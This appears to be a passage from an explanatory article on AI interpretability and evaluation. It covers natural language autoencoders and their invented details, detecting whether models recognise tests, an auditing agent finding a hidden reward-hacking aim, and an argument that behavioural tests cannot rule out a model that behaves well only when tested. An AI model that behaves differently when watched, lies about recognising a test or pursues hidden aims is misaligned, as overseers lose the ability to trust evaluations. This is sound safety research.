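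The explanations contain invented details. One explanation of a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage didn't mention. The Decoder reports 64% accuracy for claims about general topics and 24% for specific details. Researchers can check such claims against the passage, but they can't check claims about what the model suspects this way. Anthropic's researchers give more weight to themes that recur at several positions, because recurring claims about the text were more often true.

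Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal. Rebuilding an activation requires a text that *identifies* it, and a false description can do that. Suppose the verbaliser names the same king whenever a passage concerns a certain dynasty. The reconstructor can learn that this name stands for the dynasty and rebuild the activations well, even if the passages never mention him. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still judge explanations mainly by how well the reconstructor can rebuild activations from them.

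An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this objection, though it used a substitute model and only 40 conversations. The true account of an activation did better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It did better than fluent accounts that contained one to four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Researchers also disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increase, and proposes a different training signal that limits this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by extending the method,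 partly by using several layers and positions, and found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tasks.

The explanations can be useful even when some of their details are false. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. In another experiment, an AI agent investigated the model that had a hidden reward-hacking aim in the four-team game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the aim in 12–15% of runs with the explanations and in under 3% without them. But the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it may have contributed some of the knowledge itself.

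A simpler way to find out whether a model recognised a test is to ask it afterwards whether it was in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the question may prompt the model to notice cues it had missed, and that a deceptive model may lie. They also accept that plain probes, which take far less computing, might be enough.

Researchers still need an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5 to show that recognising a test changes what a model does. Li and colleagues cite several other interventions that shifted safety-related behaviour, including one on Claude Opus 4.7. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than its predecessors and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

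### Two models that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can settle whether a model would behave as well outside the tests. His example is an agent that crosses a grid with deadly lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts the agent meets in use. Two different agents pass every test. One always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it when there are guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

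The general argument makes three assumptions. The tests cover finitely many interactions, a model's behaviour may depend on a cue z about whether it is in a test, and two possible models act identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Given z, the probability of a transcript with messages o₁, o₂, … and replies a₁, a₂, … is:

Π P(oᵢ | earlier transcript) · π(aᵢ | earlier transcript, oᵢ, z).

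The tester chooses messages by the same rule for both models, and by assumption both models reply by the same rule. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both models, so no statistic computed from the transcripts can distinguish the models.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such models exist. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces a model that behaves well only in tests. He trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled a test and to behave differently otherwise, so such models can exist. Testing the second agent in a single layout without guardrails would expose it, but testers of a language model don't know all the cues that reveal a test.

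He also limits how far behaviour can differ. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the cue gives about whether an interaction is a test, with tests and real use equally common. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then:

V ≤ √(2·I).

If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one point, I must be 0.00005 or less, and current tests are far above that. At an AUROC of 0.76, the lowest that Li and colleagues measured, the limit is at least about 31 points. More realistic tests can therefore lower the limit, but they would have to be almost indistinguishable from real use to bring it near zero.

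Internal evidence might distinguish between models that pass the same tests. Santos-Grueiro cautions that nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour rather than a superficial rule or behaviour specific to tests. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment tried to remove the cue that the model was being tested from inside the model instead of from the prompt. To rule out a gap between behaviour in tests and in use, the researchers would have had to find and suppress every direction that carries the cue without disturbing anything else.
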